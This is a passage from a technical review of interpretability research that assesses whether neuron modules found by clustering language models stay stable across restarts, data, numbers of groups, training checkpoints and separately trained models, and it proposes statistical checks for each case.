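$$I_q = \frac{1}{|C_m|^2}\sum_{i,j \in C_m}|r_{ij}| \;-\; \frac{1}{|C_m||C_{-m}|}\sum_{i\in C_m}\sum_{j \in C_{-m}}|r_{ij}|$$

Here $C_{-m}$ contains all the other components, and an ideal cluster scores 1. Changing only the starting point tests the algorithm, while resampling the data tests whether there was enough data. One example used 15 runs of ICA on magnetic recordings from a person's head and grouped the results into 20 clusters. The most reliable clusters included signals from eye movements, the heartbeat and a digital watch, but the fourth most reliable had no known explanation.

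Himberg and Hyvärinen also note that choosing the single best run doesn't show which of its components are reliable. The same is true of partitions. The run with the highest $L$ may contain three modules that appear in every run and seven that don't.

### A protocol for restarts

These results suggest the following checks for a partition such as Yu and colleagues':

1. Run the whole clustering procedure at least 50 times on the same activation table. If 5% of starts lead to a particular solution, 20 runs have a 36% chance of missing it, 50 runs have an 8% chance and 100 runs have a 0.6% chance. Recording the activations is a separate step that need not be repeated.
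2. Use random starting partitions in one set of runs and k-means partitions in another, and check that the starts really differ. Shuffle the order of neurons and samples in every run. Keep the texts, the standardisation and the number of modules fixed, since changing those tests something else.
3. Record the final score of every run, and set aside those that are clearly worse than the best, for instance by more than 1%. Report how many there were.
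4. Calculate the ARI for every pair of remaining runs, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 runs. If the runs fall into two families that agree internally but not with each other, report both partitions.
5. Build a co-assignment matrix within each family and derive a consensus partition from it.
6. For each neuron, average its co-assignment with the other members of its consensus module. Report it as unassigned if the average is below 0.8, and list the module with the next highest average.
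7. Repeat everything after shuffling each neuron's activations across the samples. Any agreement that remains comes from the procedure.

The full matrix for the smallest Qwen model would cover about 31 billion different pairs of neurons. Storing each neuron's module label from each of 50 runs takes only 12.5 million numbers, which are enough to calculate any matrix entry when needed.

The threshold of 0.8 is a convention. If the core of a module always stays together, a neuron reaches 0.8 by joining that core in four runs out of five. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applied a similar rule to circuits in protein language models, keeping only components that appeared with at least four of five seeds. In ESM-3, 149 of 180 attention heads passed, but only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons did. In ESM-C, 3,510 of 19,233 neurons passed. Partitions of neurons may well be more stable than this, because they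 are based on each neuron's record over thousands of texts. But it would not be surprising if most neurons were left unassigned, and that result would be more informative than a complete partition.

A neuron might be unassigned for at least two reasons. If it alternates between the same two modules, like neuron 3, it may serve both. If it lands in a different module every run, it may not belong to any particular module, and IterD may be using it to even out the module sizes. Shuffling the visiting order helps expose neurons of this second kind, because a fixed order could put them in the same modules every run.

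### What the published studies report

Yu and colleagues report no restarts or random seeds. Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden at six values of $\gamma$ but don't describe repeated runs at the same value. Part of the gain from pooling the six values might therefore come from running a random algorithm six times. Pooling six runs at $\gamma = 256$ with different seeds would test this. If they explained nearly as many prompts as the six values do, the choice of levels would matter much less than it seems. Because pooled communities can overlap, the most useful stability measure would be the share of successful communities that have a close match in a rerun.

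Sun and colleagues report no comparison of their parcels across random starts either. Even a study that uses several seeds may not have tested whether its clusters are stable. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) used five seeds in an analysis of 128 clusters in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but it states that it kept the activations and the cluster graph fixed and repeated only the later stages. Agreement between those runs shows that the later calculations are repeatable, but not whether the 128 clusters are.

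## Whether modules survive a change of data, number of groups or model

Restarting the procedure changes only its random choices and keeps the activation table fixed. A harder test changes the texts, the number of groups, the stage of training or the model. Agreement after such a change is better evidence of modules than agreement between restarts, but disagreement is harder to interpret because the change may have affected which modules can be found. For example, the procedure can't find a chemistry module using texts that contain no chemistry.

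### New texts

A collection of texts is large enough if two random halves of it give the same modules. Getting the same modules from news articles and program code would show that the grouping also doesn't depend on the subject of the texts.

Liu and colleagues looked at both kinds of change when they applied ICA to the outputs of feed-forward layers. They took 100 samples from each of four datasets, analysed the samples jointly, and obtained ten template networks. They then analysed 100 new samples one at a time, extracting ten networks from each. A new network matched a template if their Jaccard overlap was above 0.2. These are the total matches for all ten templates:

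| Model | News | Wikipedia | Maths | Code | Most matches for one template in one dataset | Template and dataset combinations without a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 294 | 743 | 658 | 1,021 | 208 | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 178 | 173 | 111 | 186 | 73 | 23 of 40 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 4 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 34 of 40 |

Matches are common in GPT-2, patchy in Qwen2.5-3B and almost absent in ChatGLM3-6B. One of Qwen's ten templates had 55 to 73 matches in every dataset. Another had 64 in code and none elsewhere, as expected of a network specific to code. Four had no more than three matches in any dataset.

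The GPT-2 counts are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Two networks of equal size pass the threshold of 0.2 if they share a third of their members. Liu and colleagues chose this threshold because networks above it look reasonably similar to the eye. One template had 208 matches in the 100 Wikipedia samples, or about two networks per sample. The total for code is larger than the 1,000 networks that 100 samples would provide, so some networks must match several templates. A few outputs with very high variance could appear in most networks and cause many of these matches, and could also explain the damage from masking the networks. Recounting without the outputs that appear in most networks would show how much agreement remains.

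Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few to separate them, and that short texts contain too little data to extract more components. They don't conclude that larger models have fewer stable networks. The GPT-2 results fit the point about short texts, since news items are only a few sentences long and had the fewest matches. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, news had about as many matches as Wikipedia and code. Size alone also doesn't seem to explain the drop from 648 matches in Qwen2.5-3B to 19 in ChatGLM3-6B, which is only about twice as large. The two models come from different developers, so other differences could matter as much.

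One could test the explanation by taking two separate sets of several hundred samples, analysing the samples in each set together, and matching the resulting templates. If the templates recur, single texts were too short; if they don't, the templates themselves are unstable, which would explain their absence from single texts. Extracting 20, 50 and 100 components from long texts would test whether functions are more finely divided, but accidental matches would also increase, so each count would need a comparison with templates whose members have been shuffled within layers. Running these tests on several sizes of Qwen2.5 would separate the effect of model size from that of the developer.

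Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their communities are sensitive to the data used to build the graph, but they don't measure how sensitive. The communities explain 10.21% of the prompts used for discovery and 10.28% of new ones, so they work about as well on new prompts, but this doesn't show that a graph built from the new prompts would have the same communities.

Repeating the search on each half of the ten million prompts would answer that question, provided the thresholds change too. The edge weights grow with the square root of the number of prompts, so with half as many prompts, a resolution $\gamma$ of 256 would require about 1.4 times as much overlap between neurons. Lowering $\gamma$ to about 181 would correct for this. Without the correction, the two halves could produce matching communities that are smaller than those from the full collection. Comparing communities from mathematical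 pages with those from Wikipedia would show which ones depend on the subject.

### A different number of groups

Yu and colleagues compare partitions of Qwen2.5-3B into 10, 15 and 20 modules and describe them as a hierarchy. The 10-module partition has a module called "Algorithmic Programming", while the 20-module partition has several narrower ones, including "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Software & System Programming". Similarly, "Writing" is replaced by modules for creative, formal and professional writing.

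The comparison uses only the names that a language model gave the modules, not the neurons in them. The method doesn't force the smaller modules to be subsets of the larger ones. A module for professional writing could take most of its neurons from a larger module for something else, and the names would look just as orderly.

A direct test asks what share of each small module comes from a single large one. If $C'_j$ is a module from the partition into 20 and $C_i$ is one from the partition into 10, the nesting of $C'_j$ is

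$$\mathrm{nest}(j) = \max_i \frac{|C'_j \cap C_i|}{|C'_j|}$$

The score is 1 if all the neurons in the small module come from the same large module. The ARI is unsuitable here because it counts every split as disagreement. Even if each of ten equal modules split exactly in half, the ARI would be only 0.64.

Yu and colleagues report no such shares, so the counts below are invented. Each small module has 20,000 neurons, close to the average for this model:

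| Small module | From "Algorithmic Programming" | From "Writing" | From the largest other source | From the remaining seven | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Analysis & Debugging | 17,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.85 |
| Software & System Programming | 9,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0.45 |
| Creative Writing | 500 | 16,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 0.80 |
| Formal Writing | 1,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 0.60 |
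| Professional Writing | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 0.35 |

By these counts, "Code Analysis & Debugging" and "Creative Writing" would mostly fall within the expected larger modules. "Professional Writing" would not, because more of it comes from another module than from "Writing".

A random set of 20,000 neurons would take about 10% from each large module, so even 0.35 is far above chance. But chance is too easy a comparison, because the earlier example of neurons spread evenly around a circle, which has no groups, scores much higher. If we cut the circle into ten equal arcs, and separately into twenty starting at a random point, half of the small arcs fall entirely inside a large one. A boundary splits each of the others, and the larger piece is on average three quarters of the arc. The average nesting is therefore 0.875, well above the 0.61 in the invented table.

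High average nesting is therefore compatible with having no natural groups. The individual nesting values are more informative, because nearly all of them would be close to 1 in a real hierarchy, while half of the small arcs on the circle would straddle a boundary. If two restarts with ten modules place only 80% of neurons in matching modules, one can't expect the modules from a run with twenty to nest perfectly in either. The ten-module and twenty-module runs must also start independently, since a search for twenty modules that begins by splitting the ten could find a hierarchy only because of that starting point.

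The objective favors modules of balanced sizes, which would cause some of the disagreement between 10 and 15 modules. Fifteen equal modules can't nest inside ten equal ones, because each large module has room for one and a half small ones. On average, at most 0.83 of a small module can lie inside a single large one, so doubling the number of groups makes a fairer test. The same formula could show whether the communities found in Llama-3.1-8B at a high resolution are parts of those found at a lower one.

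### Earlier and later in training

A neuron keeps the same position in the model throughout a training run, so researchers can compare partitions from different checkpoints (saved versions of the model) neuron by neuron. If the same groups appeared early and persisted while the weights kept changing, they would not be just an accident of the final weights.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to this in their 2023 work on experts. They trained the base versions of T5 and Switch Transformer from scratch and saved checkpoints along the way. At each one, they scored every neuron on narrow functions, as in their other experiments, and gave each expert the average score of its neurons. They then ranked the experts in each layer and compared the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints with Spearman's correlation:

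$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, and $d_i$ is the number of places expert $i$ moved. If the middle two of four experts swap places, the squared moves add to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8. They made the same comparison for individual neurons.

The correlation for experts reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, while the ranking of neurons settled only after about 75%. Experts made of random neurons also settled more slowly than real experts. The share of experts with unusually many specialised neurons also rose early, then stayed fairly level. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a transformer first builds a coarse modular structure and then learns the finer functions of its neurons.

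For T5, however, they took the grouping from the last checkpoint and applied it to all the earlier ones. Each expert therefore had the same neurons throughout the experiment, so the result doesn't show that clustering the neurons afresh at 15% of training would have given the same experts. Switch Transformer's experts are built in, so they can show when roles settle but not when neurons form groups.

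Averaging can also make experts look stable before their neurons do. If a neuron's score at each checkpoint is a lasting part plus independent noise, and the two parts have equal variance across neurons, then the neurons' scores at two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5. The average scores of random groups of 200 neurons have the same correlation, because averaging shrinks both parts equally. If the groups instead collect similar neurons, so that a tenth of the lasting variance is between groups, averaging removes most of the noise but keeps the differences between groups, and the correlation for groups rises to about 0.95. This reproduces the whole pattern, including the slower random groups, even though the groups and the neurons developed at the same time.

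The result is still evidence of some early organisation, because averaging helps only if the neurons that end up in the same expert already have something in common early in training. That is a much weaker conclusion than the claim that modules form first.

High agreement between neighbouring checkpoints can also hide slow change. If the correlation across each interval were 0.9 and the changes were independent, the correlation across ten intervals would be about 0.35. Comparing every checkpoint with the final one would avoid this. A fuller test would cluster the neurons separately at each checkpoint and calculate the ARI between each partition and the final one. Restarting the clustering several times at each checkpoint would show how much of the disagreement comes from the clustering itself.

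### Neurons that recur in other models

Neurons at the same position in two separately trained models, such as neuron 3,000 in layer 10, have no special relation to each other, so researchers can't directly calculate the ARI between the models' partitions. They can only give both models the same texts and look for neurons, or groups of neurons, with similar activity.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared individual neurons across five models that differed only in their random seed. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. Some correlation would arise because the models process the same information. To estimate how much, they replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons, which approximately preserves the layer's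 information but destroys the individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if its highest correlation, averaged over the other models, exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (1.3%) qualified as universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT2-small. The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, such as responding to medical text or to a comma in the previous token, and most were active rarely but strongly. A neuron's closest counterparts in the other models tended to be at a similar depth.

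In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five versions of GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% when training was a quarter complete to 5.71% when it was three quarters complete, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained universal at a later one. The share depends heavily on the excess required to count a neuron as universal. At the last of these checkpoints, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

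They also report that removing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this means the model barely needs about 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. The effect of removing the universal neurons would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the effect of removing equally many non-universal neurons from the same layers.

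More recent work compares models that differ in much more than their seed. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched neurons between the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. Two neurons matched if each was the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. The number of matches $R$ grew with the number of neurons $N$ approximately as

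$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.5 \lesssim \alpha \lesssim 0.7$$

Larger models therefore share more neurons in total, but these make up a smaller fraction of each model. The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, this fiftyfold increase multiplies the number of matches by about ten, so the matched fraction in the largest model is about a fifth of that in the smallest. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

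Dravid and colleagues found that the matched neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest remain less selective. They explain both results by competition for neurons. In their account, important features have neurons mostly dedicated to them, which makes these neurons recognisable in other models, while each model mixes the less important features in its own way. Their matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so some pairs may be weakly related, and their numbers aren't comparable with the percentages for GPT-2.

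Most neurons in the GPT-2 models have no close counterpart even after a change of seed, so two models' modules can't consist of matching neurons. But the models could still have modules that perform the same functions with different neurons. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary of features for several language models, illustrates how information can recur without matching units. When it paired individual coordinates of the models' internal representations, the median correlation was only 0.14, but a linear map that combined all the coordinates explained about 61% of the variation in the other model's representation.

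One could partly compare partitions by dividing two GPT-2 models into modules separately and calculating the ARI only for the recurring neurons, those with a close counterpart in the other model. In GPT2-medium, about 1,250 neurons would be enough for a reliable ARI. Since these neurons are unusually selective, and probably easier to group, the result would likely overstate the agreement among the rest. None of these three neuron studies tested groups, and Nandan and colleagues list families of neurons as future work.

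### Matching whole modules by their activity

Another option is to match modules across models by their average activity. *FNF*, which detects whether one model derives from another, does this with functional networks made from the outputs of transformer blocks, which combine the attention and feed-forward parts, rather than from individual neurons. Liu and colleagues run ICA on these outputs for ten Wikipedia texts and extract 64 networks from each model. Averaging the activity within a network gives one value per token. They calculate Spearman's correlation between every network in one model and every network in the other, average each pair's correlation over the ten texts, and report the largest of the 4,096 results.

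| Models compared | Largest correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0.95 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and four other models fine-tuned from Llama-2 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B (chat versions) | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B (chat versions) | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat and two models with its architecture, trained from scratch on other data | 0.21 and 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat version) and three models from other families | 0.17 to 0.38 |

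The score separates the related models from the unrelated ones in these tests. Liu and colleagues also renumbered the units of three models, which doesn't change what the models compute. The scores between the original and renumbered models were above 0.99, so the method can match a network to a renumbered copy of itself.

Qwen2.5 models of different sizes have different widths, so one can't simply be a copy of another. Yet their best-matching networks are more alike than those of two models with the same architecture but different training data. This suggests that training data and methods influence the networks more than architecture does, although the evidence comes from few models.

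One similar pair of networks is enough for a high score, even though the other 63 networks in each model could be entirely different. The matching pair might respond to something as general as the beginning of a text. The scores also don't closely track the amount of further training. Vicuna was fine-tuned on 370 million tokens and scored 0.60, while Llemma was fine-tuned on 700 billion and scored 0.83.

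The calculation also assumes that both models split a text into the same tokens, but models from different families often don't. Misaligned tokens could lower the models' scores even if their networks were similar. Dravid and colleagues align the text positions before comparing neurons, and the same step would help here.

A better test for shared modules would pair the networks one to one and report how many pairs exceed a threshold, with the same count for networks of random units. The random comparison matters because code differs so much from prose that even poorly chosen groups in two models may show similar changes in average activity. Sun and colleagues included random baselines when they matched parcels of learned features across three models, and they describe the organisation as partially shared.

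### Similar tasks in different models

Han and colleagues compare models without matching any neurons. Their 46 tasks form 1,035 pairs, each with an overlap between its two sets of influential neurons. They compared the order of these overlaps between their six models with Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{comparisons in the same order} - \text{comparisons in the opposite order}}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

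The average over the 15 pairs of models was 0.70 for overlap between tasks. This means that, leaving ties aside, two models had the same order in about 85% of comparisons, such as whether addition overlaps more with subtraction than with grammar. For the damage that removing one task's neurons does to another task, the average was 0.59, or the same order in about 80% of comparisons.

This is strong evidence that the models relate tasks to one another in similar ways. That similarity could help an engineer predict which other abilities an edit might harm in an untested model. But the calculation doesn't show which neurons the tasks share, what those neurons do or where they are. Two models could have all the same overlaps between tasks even if the neurons involved have quite different activity.

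Kendall's $\tau$ also ignores the size of the differences, as two invented models show:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap in model X | Overlap in model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 60% | 12% |
| Addition and program code | 20% | 11% |
| Addition and subject–verb agreement | 1% | 10% |

The order is the same in both models, so $\tau$ is 1. But in model X, addition shares far more neurons with subtraction than with grammar, while in model Y it shares about equally few with all three tasks. The six real models aren't this different, since each has more overlap within domains than across them. That finding comes from the overlaps themselves, not from the correlation of 0.70.

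Some of the agreement may also come from the prompts. All six models received the same tasks, and tasks with similar wording could share neurons in any model that represents meaning. Han and colleagues' controls suggest that meaning explains only part of the overlap within models, but the agreement between models needs its own control. One could subtract from each overlap the part that prompt similarity predicts, then recalculate $\tau$ from the remainder.

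To show that two models share an arithmetic module, a researcher would have to identify the neurons common to many arithmetic tasks in each model and compare the two groups' activity on new text. The groups should resemble each other more than either resembles random groups with equally strong activity, and removing each group from its model should cause similar errors.
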